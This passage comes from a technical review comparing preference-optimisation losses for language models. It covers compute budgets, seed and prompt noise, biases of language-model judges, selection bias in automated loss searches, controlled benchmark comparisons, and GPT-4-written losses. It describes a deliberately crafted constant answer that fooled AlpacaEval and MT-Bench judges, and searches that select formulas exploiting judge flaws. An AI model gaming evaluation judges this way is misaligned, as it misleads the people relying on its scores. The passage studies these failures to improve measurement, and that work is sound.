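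Their standard sweep covered every combination of six betas and four learning rates, or 24 runs per loss, and they repeated it for each model and dataset. Each run took three to six hours on eight Nvidia A100 graphics processors (GPUs). That is 24 to 48 GPU-hours per run and 576 to 1,152 per sweep, so one sweep occupies an eight-GPU machine for three to six days.

Gorbatovski and colleagues report using 651 GPU-days in total. The sweeps they list add up to more than 800 runs even without their maths experiments, so the average run must have taken less than 20 GPU-hours, and the range of three to six hours probably describes the longer runs. They also shortened some sweeps where that seemed safe. On the Llama models they skipped the lowest learning rate for DPO and IPO, which left 18 runs, and for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model they tried only one learning rate, which left seven runs.

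Much cheaper studies are possible. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 runs on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The runs took roughly 235 hours on H100s, the A100's successor, and cost $705 at $3 an hour. The table compares the costs of single runs in the two studies and multiplies each by 24. SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

| Study, model size and method | Hardware | Time per run | GPU-hours per run | GPU-hours for 24 runs |
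|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, 0.5 billion, DPO | 1 H100 | 4 min | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| Li, 1.5 billion, DPO | 1 H100 | 20 min | 0.33 | 8 |
| Li, 1.5 billion, SGRPO | 2 H100s | 84 min | 2.8 | 67 |
| Li, 7 billion, DPO | 1 H100 | 6 h | 6 | 144 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, up to 8 billion | 8 A100s | 3–6 h | 24–48 | 576–1,152 |

Li reduced the computation needed in several ways, which explains the gap between the last two rows. Li trained on short maths problems with a limit of 512 tokens, while Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on general instructions with a limit of 4,096. At 7 billion parameters, Li also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

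Skipping hyperparameter sweeps saved the most compute. Li ran 20 variants of DPO at their published default settings with five random seeds each, which took 100 runs and about 30 GPU-hours. A 24-point sweep for every variant and seed would have taken 2,400 runs and about 720 GPU-hours. Li defends the defaults because most practitioners use them, which is reasonable if the goal is to advise practitioners. But a loss that does badly at its defaults may only need a different beta.

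Training compute rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the sweep that took 576 to 1,152 GPU-hours at 8 billion parameters would take about 5,000 to 10,000 at 70 billion. Testing on a small model takes less compute, but the result may not carry over to a larger one. Li found that the ranking of the losses changed between 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Evaluation took about 60 of Li's 235 GPU-hours. The smallest models took four minutes to train and 5 to 30 minutes to evaluate. Using a language model as the judge adds a small fee. If each comparison uses 1,500 tokens, the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2 require 1.2 million tokens, or about $3 at GPT-4o's price in early 2026. Judging a model on more prompts therefore costs far less than training it again.

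Both budgets count machine time but not the hours people spent. For small models, those hours may well be the larger expense, since $705 buys little of a researcher's time. A program that proposes its own formulas saves some of this labour, but testing each formula still requires training a model.

An automated search can therefore test many formulas crudely or a few well. At Li's prices for a 7-billion-parameter model, testing 100 candidates with one run each would take 600 GPU-hours and cost $1,800. A full hyperparameter sweep for every candidate would raise the total to $43,200. Lu and colleagues ran each candidate once with fixed hyperparameters, so their results favour formulas that happen to suit those settings.

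Other kinds of search need even more runs. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) trained 256 agents for each step of their search. With 7-billion-parameter language models, a single step would have taken about 1,500 GPU-hours. They searched on simulated robots instead.

### Noise from prompts and seeds

A win rate on a few hundred prompts is an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. If the true win rate is $p$ and the benchmark has $n$ prompts, the standard error is approximately

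$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A win rate of 30% on 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which agrees with the 1.6 to 1.7 points that Alfano and colleagues report for AlpacaEval. A win rate of 20% on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as the judge, has a standard error of 1.8 points. MT-Bench averages scores of 1 to 10 over only 80 questions. If the scores for individual questions have a standard deviation of 2, the average has a standard error of about 0.2, which is as large as many of the differences researchers want to detect.

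Comparing two losses involves two such errors. If they are independent, the standard error of the difference is $1.6\sqrt{2}=2.3$ points, so a gap of less than about 4.5 points could easily be chance. In practice both models answer the same prompts, and some of the error cancels because a prompt hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.6. Reliably detecting a one-point difference would still take thousands of prompts.

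More prompts don't reduce the second source of noise, the random seed. The seed determines, among other things, the order of the training examples, so two runs with the same loss, data and settings can produce models of different quality. When Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO twice, it solved 16.5% of the GSM8K test problems after one run and 12.4% after the other.

Li nearly missed this variation because of a software fault. The component that orders the training data defaulted to seed 0, and the training code never passed it the intended seed. Repeated runs were therefore identical, and DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% three times. The original scores turned out to be lucky. After the fix, three DPO runs scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7% over three new runs, none of which came within two points of the original.

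In the rerun at 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the loss. These figures are slightly too low because Li divides by the number of runs instead of by one less than that, which matters with only three runs. The larger set of 100 runs gives 2.3 points for DPO and up to 5.1 for other losses. But Li also writes that 12 of the 20 losses in that set ended training with identical loss values for all five seeds. That is hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy listed for each of them, so the rerun is the safer source.

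With noise of this size, even five seeds per loss can't rule out that a variant is a point or two better than DPO, though they can catch a bad loss. Li claims an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but with a standard deviation of 2.3 points that would take about 80 seeds per loss. In the 100-run set, ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the difference wasn't significant at Li's threshold, which was the usual 5% divided by 19 to account for the 19 comparisons. Without that correction, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 62% if the tests were independent.

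### What language-model judges get wrong

Averaging removes a judge's random mistakes, but not its biases. If a judge tends to score long answers higher, for instance, a loss that makes the model wordier has an advantage on every prompt. In one experiment by Alfano and colleagues, with Llama 3.1 70B (2024) as the judge, DPO beat CPO by 1.8 points in raw win rate and by 7.8 points after correcting for length.

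Newer judges seem less biased by length. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. The paper warns against generalising, since it used only one set of judge instructions and one measure of length bias.

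*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) gives a reason to take the warning seriously. It covers 12 types of bias, including length and position, and finds that most of the judges it tested still have severe biases. It measures how judges respond to altered answers, whereas Norman and colleagues looked for a correlation in ordinary answers, so a judge could pass their test and still fail the one with altered answers. The two studies also used different judges, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the March study singles out as still susceptible, dates from early 2025.

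Position bias varies more from judge to judge. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an impartial judge would favour each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.2 percentage points of that. Qwen 3 8B was 19 points off, favouring one position about 69% of the time. It was also the most repeatable judge they measured, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, so getting the same verdict twice is no evidence that it is right.

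The study's figures for agreement with human experts need some care. On MT-Bench comparisons, the judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But with that value, 85% agreement would give a kappa of

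$$\kappa=\frac{0.85-0.33}{1-0.33}\approx 0.77.$$

More likely, most of the gap arises because the 85% figure excludes pairs that the experts called ties, while kappa seems to include them. If so, the judges are fairly good at picking the better answer when there is one, but poor at recognising ties. This weakness matters when comparing losses, because many pairs of answers will be close.

A judge that matches people's preferences may also miss errors. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the experts on 84% of MT-Bench comparisons but picked the correct answer only 66% of the time on JudgeBench, whose labels are based on objective correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85% on MT-Bench and 96% on JudgeBench. However, better judges don't change the scores that older ones already gave, and much of the published evidence on preference losses relies on scores from GPT-4 Turbo, which was not among the 21 judges.

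Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed how badly that judge can fail in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. They submitted a "model" that gives the same uninformative answer to every prompt, and it reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 and a score of 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. They had designed the answer to confuse the judge, and ordinary boastful answers won less than 1% of the time, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce such an answer by accident. The length correction made the error worse, raising the win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the answer was short.

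Maths benchmarks check the final answer instead of using a judge, but the score still depends on which answer formats the checker accepts. Before any preference training, the 3-billion-parameter model in Li's study scored 10.7% on GSM8K when the answer had to appear in a fixed format, and 62.9% when the checker accepted other formats. At 7 billion parameters, changing the checker reversed the ranking of DPO and SimPO. A loss can therefore raise a maths score by teaching the model to format its answers.

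### Why the best of many looks better than it is

Now suppose that someone tests 100 losses that are all equally good. Each measured score is the common true value plus noise, and the highest score belongs to whichever loss had the most luck. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected lead of the best of $N$ candidates over their common mean is

$$\sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,N\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz,$$

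where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a draw below $z$. The factor $\Phi(z)^{N-1}$ is the probability that all the other candidates fall below $z$. For 100 candidates the integral is about 2.5.

| Candidates tested | Expected lead of the best, in standard deviations | Lead with noise of 1.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.9 |
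| 20 | 1.87 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.2 |

If each of the 100 losses has a true win rate of 30%, the winner will score about 34% on average, then fall back to 30% on a fresh test. Adding seed noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to the 1.6 from sampling gives a total of about 2.6 and raises the winner's expected lead from 4.0 points to 6.4. Testing every loss on the same prompts reduces the lead, because an error that raises all the scores equally doesn't change their ranking. If half of the variance in the sampling error is common to all the losses, the lead from sampling error alone falls from 4.0 points to 2.8.

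Picking the best-scoring candidate still helps, because real candidates differ in quality. Suppose their true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.24, and the best of 100 appears to be 5.6 points above average. Real differences account for only a fifth of the variance in the scores, so on average only a fifth of that lead is real, and the chosen loss is about 1.1 points better than average.

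The calculation is the same whether people or a program proposed the candidates. If 100 research groups each try one loss and only the group with the best score publishes, the published score is too high by the same amount as the best score from a program's search over 100 losses. A program keeps a record of its attempts, so a reader can correct for their number. Papers on hand-designed losses seldom list the discarded formulas, and nobody can count the ones that never led to a paper.

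Unequal tuning creates the same bias between a new loss and its baseline. If a researcher reports the best of 24 runs for the new loss but only one run for DPO, the new loss leads by about 1.9 standard deviations of the noise, or 3.1 points, even if the settings make no real difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues avoid most of this bias by sweeping settings for every loss. But they chose the settings by AlpacaEval 2 score and report results on the same benchmark, so the winning scores are probably a little too high.

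Their sweeps also varied in size. On the 8-billion-parameter model, one loss had 36 runs and SimPO had seven, so luck alone could give the first loss an advantage of up to 1.2 points. As a check, they compared the average of each loss's three best configurations, which is less sensitive to a single lucky run.

### When a search exploits the score

Retesting a formula on fresh prompts can expose a lucky score, but it won't expose a flaw in the judge if the same judge scores the new answers. If one formula in 200 makes the model write in a way that the judge overrates by 20 points, a researcher who tries five formulas has a 2.5% chance of finding one. A program that tries 1,000 has a 99% chance, and it will then select that formula as the best.

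A search also uses its scores to choose what to try next, so once a candidate has exploited a flaw, the program proposes more like it. For example, the constant answer that Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%, and a random search guided by the judge's responses raised it to 86.5%. A researcher who runs a few trials usually reads some of the model's answers and would notice nonsense, but a program that receives only a score can't.

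Alfano and colleagues had a related problem, although they selected losses using the true reward in their robot simulation rather than a judge. Some of the best-scoring losses did poorly when used to train language models. They suspect that these losses had overfitted to the simulated task, where the preference data covered most of the situations that could arise, whereas language data covers only a tiny fraction of possible responses. They also note that the learned functions had irregular shapes outside the range of log-probabilities seen during the search. They didn't test these explanations separately.

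### Testing the winner again

The simplest guard against selection bias is to choose a loss using one set of prompts and report its score on another set that the search never touched. A benchmark that a field has used for years no longer qualifies, because researchers have already used its scores to decide which losses to keep.

Testing the winner on new prompts doesn't remove the luck of its training run, so it also has to be retrained with new seeds. Only the finalists need this retraining. Suppose a program tests 100 losses once each, then retrains the best five with five new seeds each. That takes 125 runs, compared with 500 to give every candidate five seeds. At six GPU-hours per run, the 125 runs take 750 GPU-hours and cost $2,250, compared with $9,000 for all 500. The finalists' first scores have to be discarded because luck inflated them. Averaging over five seeds cuts seed noise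 from 2 points to 0.9, and picking the best of the five finalists then inflates the winning score by only about one point.

For the judge's biases, showing each pair in both orders cancels most of the effect of position. Norman and colleagues also recommend validating a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. Using several judges helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. If $k$ judges have equally large errors with correlation $r$, averaging their verdicts multiplies the variance of the error by

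$$r+\frac{1-r}{k}.$$

Five judges with independent errors reduce the typical error by 55%, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the reduction is only 18% and adding more judges hardly helps. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore treats the correlation as something to measure before relying on a jury. Its main panel has eight judges but only two model families, Qwen and MiniMax, and judges from one family may well make the same mistakes. When a search selects on one judge's score, it is more useful to reserve a judge from another family for the finalists.

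## Controlled comparisons of hand-designed losses

Papers that introduce a preference loss usually report that it beats DPO, but each tends to use its own model, data and benchmarks, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the loss itself. A few researchers have since trained models with the published losses under common conditions, and their results are the best available estimate of how much hand-designed losses have improved on DPO.

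### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses in an ICML 2026 paper. They first had to separate each loss from its usual training procedure. ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage, so they removed its SFT term, ran SFT first, and then trained with only the preference term. They did the same for aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), another one-stage method.

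With Llama 3.1 8B, training in two stages raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. DPO's lead over the original form of ORPO therefore came from the order of training rather than from its formula. ASFT gained less, rising from 14.5% to 16.4%. Keeping the SFT term in the second stage gave the lowest scores, 13.4% for ORPO and 11.4% for ASFT. The preference terms of both losses already raise the probability of the chosen response, so the extra term is partly redundant.

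Gorbatovski and colleagues also added a beta parameter to ORPO and ASFT. The original formulas omit beta, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. Tuning beta raised the win rate on the 8-billion-parameter model by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 points for ASFT. On Reddit summaries, ASFT gained 43 points.

For the main comparison, they ran SFT on about 208,000 conversations from the UltraChat dataset and preference training on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They also trained Qwen 2.5 models on maths problems and averaged the results over six benchmarks that check the final answer. The table shows each loss's score at the best settings they found. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates in percent.

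| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | 8B, average of three best settings | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 5.0 | 10.3 | | 24.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
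| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 30.8 |

At 8 billion parameters, the best and worst of the four pairwise losses are 1.4 points apart. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8, so four equally good losses would typically spread over about 1.6 points if their errors were independent. ORPO ranks first because of a single good configuration, and it drops to last when we average each loss's three best settings. On maths, DPO has the highest average at both 7 and 14 billion parameters, but it leads ORPO by only 0.01 points at 14 billion.

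Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, once tuned, the other losses match DPO or do worse. On the easier task of summarising Reddit posts, 3-billion-parameter models trained with each of the eight losses beat the reference summaries in 87% to 93% of comparisons, up from 36% after SFT alone. Scores that high leave little room to detect a better loss. The AlpacaEval scores are far from the maximum, so they are better evidence that the pairwise losses are about equally good.

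### Pairwise against pointwise losses

At 8 billion parameters, the larger gap is between the pairwise losses, which average 27.7%, and the pointwise losses, which average 22.6%. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, while a pointwise loss has a separate term for each response.

The kind of score a loss uses seems to matter much less. ORPO and ASFT both use the odds of a response, yet ORPO performs 7.4 points better. DPO and ORPO use different scores but perform similarly.

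With only eight losses, the pairwise and pointwise groups could differ by chance. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. At 8 billion parameters, the pairwise-pointwise division gives the largest gap in average score of all 70 on four measures: both AlpacaEval win rates, Arena-Hard, and MT-Bench with Kimi K2.5 as the judge. The p-value for each is 1/70, or about 0.014, the lowest this test can give. The four results are not independent, because they come from the same eight trained models. At 3 billion parameters, only two of the four measures reach that p-value.

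For a more direct test, Gorbatovski and colleagues put each of two further scores into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss on the maths task. At 14 billion parameters, the pairwise version averaged 31.6% and the pointwise version 29.2% with the score from the AlphaPO method. With a score based on a different divergence from the reference model, the figures were 28.4% and 27.5%. At 7 billion parameters, both gaps were 0.3 points or less.

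They attribute the gap to the way each kind of loss treats prompts. Suppose that a model scores the chosen response at 2 and the rejected one at 1. The logistic pairwise loss is $\log(1+e^{-1})=0.31$. If both scores fall by 1.5, to 0.5 and −0.5, the difference is still 1 and the loss is still 0.31. ASFT's loss, with beta at 1, is

$$\log(1+e^{-r_w})+\log(1+e^{r_l}),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two scores. It falls from 1.44 to 0.95 when both scores drop, even though the model separates the responses no better than before. So if the model gives high scores to every response to some prompt, a pointwise loss trains it to remove that prompt's advantage. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that this uses up capacity the model could have spent on pairs it still ranks wrongly.

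A test of the idea used a tiny network and artificial data, with the same bonus added to both responses for half of the prompts. Without the bonus, networks trained with each loss ranked the responses equally well. With the bonus, the results overlapped when the network had one hidden unit, and pairwise losses did better when it had three. The gap disappeared with more than four units, presumably because the network could then both remove the bonus and rank the pairs.

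The real models fit this pattern if summarisation was easy for the 3-billion-parameter model, general instructions were too hard for it, and the 8-billion-parameter model fell in between. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not measure difficulty separately, so the fit is loose. The theory predicts that, on a fixed task, the pairwise advantage should vanish again once the model is large enough. This could be tested, but their largest model had 14 billion parameters.

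The Mistral 7B results complicate the conclusion that only the type of ranking matters. Every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one, but on AlpacaEval SimPO led the pointwise Cal-DPO by only 0.6 points. SimPO and IPO, both pairwise, scored almost the same on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard SimPO scored 22.3% and IPO 15.9%. That gap is twice the 3.2 points between IPO and Cal-DPO, though some of SimPO's lead may come from an extra search over seven values of its margin.

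### Twenty variants at their default settings

Li tested more losses but tuned them less. The 100 runs with DPO and 19 alternatives used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K.

Models trained with DPO solved 49.8% of the test problems on average. Eleven alternative losses scored higher and eight scored lower. After correction for 19 comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO, at 38.2%, was significantly worse.

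A second experiment tested a few methods at different model sizes. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems solved. The last column shows the scores at 7 billion parameters when the checker accepted answers in other formats.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, lenient checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
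| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller model sizes but first at 7 billion parameters. Li considers this a complete reversal driven by scale. The 7-billion-parameter runs used LoRA and the smaller ones in the table didn't, but LoRA is an unlikely cause because repeating the 3-billion-parameter runs with it hardly changed the scores.

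The reversal is still doubtful. At 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, Li fixed the fault that made runs with different seeds identical, but the fault remains at 7 billion, so each score there effectively comes from one run. SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points, and the standard error of that difference on 1,319 test problems is about 1.4 points, not counting variation between seeds. With the lenient checker, SimPO comes fourth of five. Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested both losses on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, and DPO scored 83.0% to SimPO's 78.9%. They started from the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one and trained on different data, so both results can be right, but together they rule out a general rule that SimPO wins at that size.

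SimPO's poor scores at small sizes may come from its settings. Li says the variants used their published defaults, but lists a beta of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5 for SimPO, which is a margin-to-beta ratio of 5. Gorbatovski and colleagues report that SimPO's designers recommend a ratio of 0.5, and found that a beta of 20 worked best for Qwen maths. With Li's values, a pair meets the margin only if the chosen response's average log-probability per token is at least 5 nats higher than the rejected one's. Each token would then be about 150 times as probable on average, which hardly ever happens with two answers to the same maths problem. The loss therefore keeps training the model to widen the gap on nearly every pair, with almost constant strength, however well the model already ranks the pair. Li's one significant result is thus evidence about SimPO at an unusual setting.

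The study also supports narrower conclusions because it has a single author, one family of models, and training data from one narrow task. In addition, three of the variants trained abnormally. The loss for one of these, SPPO, rose to 84, yet the model still solved 52.6% of the problems, more than DPO's average.

Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, a set of harder problems, and on three general benchmarks. The methods differed by only about half a point on each, which Li takes as a sign that the choice of algorithm matters only on the trained task. But training on school maths barely changed the general scores, which were 59.3% before training and between 59.0% and 59.5% after it, so they couldn't have revealed a difference between losses.

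### Why "no significant winner" is not "no difference"

Li's experiment could easily have missed a better loss. ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points, with a p-value of 0.013, which did not meet the corrected threshold of 0.0026. The usual 95% confidence interval for this lead runs from about 1 to 7 points, but an interval that matches the corrected threshold runs from about −2 to 10. The data are therefore compatible with ORPO being slightly worse than DPO or better by a useful margin.

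With five seeds per loss and DPO's spread of 2.3 points between seeds, an alternative with a similar spread has to lead by about 6 points to pass the threshold. If its true lead were 4 points, it would pass only about one time in six. The correction is a reasonable guard against choosing a loss that scored well by chance, but most real improvements of this size would go undetected.

Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest-scoring losses, the averages of the remaining 18 have a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If all 18 were equally good, the listed variation between seeds would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.1. At face value, the losses do differ, typically by about 2 points, but this estimate is rough because it is unclear how the seeds worked in this set of runs.

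These differences don't necessarily come from the formulas. Li ran each loss at a single default setting, which may suit some losses better than others. ORPO also contains an SFT term, and plain SFT scored 54.4% at this size, slightly more than ORPO's 53.9%, so ORPO's lead over DPO could come from that term alone. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned every loss and found a much smaller spread among the pairwise losses, which suggests that default settings explain much of the difference in Li's results.

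### The loss compared with data, scale and training method

Li ranks four design decisions by how much they change the GSM8K score: model scale (about 50 points), training paradigm (about 10), online or offline training (about 9), and the loss function (about 1). In online training, as in GRPO, the model generates new answers during training, while offline training uses a fixed set of pairs.

The order is plausible, but the numbers don't measure comparable things. The 7-billion-parameter model already scored 56 points higher than the 0.5-billion-parameter model before this training began, so the figure for scale mostly reflects the choice of a stronger starting model. The 9 points for online training are how far Li's version of GRPO beat DPO at 1.5 billion parameters. It beat IPO by less than 6 points and SFT by less than 4.

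The figure for the loss function appears out of date. Before Li fixed the seeds, DPO, IPO and KTO were 1.2 points apart at 1.5 billion parameters. Afterward they were 3.2 points apart, and at 7 billion parameters the gap was 3.6 points. Li's full set of variants spans almost 16 points, though much of that range comes from losses that did worse than DPO.

An earlier study, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), found that data mattered more than the algorithm. Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO on 14 preference datasets and averaged its scores over six types of skill. The averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Training on votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website produced the lowest average and cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The highest average came from UltraFeedback, in which a language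 model had rated each answer on several aspects.

They then compared DPO with PPO on five datasets, and PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.7 points on average. DPO also gained 0.7 points when UltraFeedback's overall score was replaced with an average of its ratings for separate aspects. PPO's small average advantage combines larger differences in both directions, since it was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. The 14 datasets ranged from 7,000 to 500,000 examples, so the comparison between them reflects the amount of data as well as its quality.

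*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger differences between methods. The researchers tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs with a 2-billion-parameter model, trying three values for each of three settings. They measured how often a 7-billion-parameter judge preferred the trained model's output to the SFT model's. The table shows some of these win rates in percent.

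| Method | Summarisation | Helpful and harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992, does as well as DPO on both tasks when a baseline is subtracted from its rewards. This suggests that newer algorithms add little to a well-tuned REINFORCE. PPO trails DPO by about 10 points here, whereas Ivison and colleagues found PPO slightly ahead. The difference may be partly because Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, which removes PPO's usual advantage over it.

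DPO and IPO differ by 18 points in dialogue, which is far outside sampling error and conflicts with the near-tie that Gorbatovski and colleagues found. Online training could explain this gap as well, since Spangher and colleagues describe only their DPO as online. If the other direct losses used fixed pairs, the comparison mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of fresher data.

The smaller gaps in this table are weak evidence of real differences. With 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points. Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at about 70%. If its mistakes are random, a true win rate of $p$ is measured as $0.3+0.4p$, so a real difference of 10 points appears as only 4. Methods that look tied could still differ considerably.

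### How much room a search has

Controlled comparisons of other families of losses have found similar results. Li cites a 2018 audit by Lucic and colleagues of generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a second network trained to detect its fakes. Most of the later variants did not significantly outperform the original under controlled conditions. In 2020, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim compared losses for metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. With equal tuning, the newer losses were at best marginally better than the old ones. These audits don't prove anything about language models, but they are a reason to expect that a new loss's published advantage will shrink when someone else tunes the baseline.

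The results at 8 billion parameters give a rough estimate of the room for improvement in preference losses. DPO raised the win rate from SFT's 10.3% to 26.8%, a gain of 16.5 points. The best of the seven alternatives scored 1.4 points higher than DPO, a difference that could be noise. DPO, which dates from 2023, therefore provided nearly all of the measured benefit. Later losses also have practical advantages that win rate doesn't measure, such as not needing a reference model or paired data.

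An automated search that keeps the same model, the same fixed preference pairs and a pairwise loss should therefore gain a point or two over a well-tuned DPO. A much larger lead would be surprising, and the baseline's settings should be checked first, since tuning beta alone raised ASFT's score by 8.3 points.

These studies tested only losses that people had thought of. Most of the 20 variants in Li's study are close relatives of DPO, built from the same few log-probabilities and often the same sigmoid. Because the formulas are so alike, we can infer little about very different losses from their similar scores. People may have explored one small family of losses thoroughly and missed a better loss outside it.

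The reply is weaker for a search that only varies the function applied to rho. Such a search can produce unfamiliar functions, but any sensible one still has to push the chosen response above the rejected one, using the same information from the same pairs. The hinge, squared and logistic functions already differ considerably in shape, yet they give similar results after tuning. No loss can recover preferences missing from the dataset, and the results of Ivison and colleagues suggest that better data would help more than a new loss.

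Changes to a loss's structure deserve more attention. Pairwise and pointwise losses differed by 5 points at 8 billion parameters, though few designers had treated that choice as important. The differences were larger still in online training. Li tried three versions of GRPO's loss at 1.5 billion parameters. A token-level version solved 58.0% of the problems, a version that works on whole answers solved 39.6%, and a third collapsed to 5.2%. (The last two figures come from checkpoints after one of the three passes through the data, which may exaggerate the gap.) In both cases, though, the large differences are between a standard method and a worse one, so they don't show how far the best existing algorithm is from the best possible one.

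## Loss functions written by a language model

The 2024 search by Lu and colleagues appears to be the first in which a language model wrote preference losses. GPT-4 wrote them as code, and the researchers named the loss they proposed DiscoPOP, for discovered preference optimisation.

### How GPT-4 searched

Each search starts with a prompt that requires GPT-4 to return its reasoning, a name for the loss and a Python function. The function must take the same four log-probabilities that DPO uses and return one number per pair. The prompt fixes beta at 0.05 and lists four known losses with their MT-Bench scores: 7.888 for DPO, 7.881 for the hinge, 7.840 for IPO and 7.603 for a paired version of KTO.

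A unit test then checks that the code runs and that its output has the right shape. If the test fails, GPT-4 receives the error message and writes another function. A function that passes replaces DPO in an existing recipe, which trains a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model for two passes through about 7,000 preference pairs. This takes half an hour on eight A100s, or four GPU-hours. GPT-4 then receives the trained model's MT-Bench score, with GPT-4 as the judge, and a request for the next loss. Training with about 100 candidates takes about 400 GPU-hours, less than Gorbatovski and colleagues' standard sweep for a single loss.

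The paper includes the log of one complete run. GPT-4 proposed 18 losses, of which four failed the unit test and 14 went on to training. Only one scored higher than DPO. The proposals read like a list of textbook techniques, including a margin, a blend of logistic and hinge losses, a squared logistic loss, a focal loss borrowed from object detection, and label smoothing. The search did build on earlier results, since the one successful loss modified the proposal just before it. But GPT-4 also misread its feedback, writing that a loss that scored 7.738 slightly outperformed the logistic loss, even though the prompt listed the logistic loss's score as 7.888.

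### Seven losses that outscored DPO

Lu and colleagues list seven discovered losses with higher MT-Bench scores than DPO.

| Loss | How it works | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| DBAQL | Logistic and exponential, mixed according to how much rho varies within the batch | 7.978 |
| AQL | Logistic and hinge, with more of the hinge as rho rises | 7.953 |
| PADLL | Logistic, at half weight when rho is negative | 7.941 |
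| AQFL | Logistic and hinge, mixed by distance from a moving threshold | 7.931 |
| CELL | Logistic and exponential in equal parts | 7.925 |
| LRML (DiscoPOP) | Logistic for low rho, exponential for high rho | 7.916 |
| PFL | Half the logistic loss if the model finds the chosen response more probable, twice the hinge if not | 7.900 |

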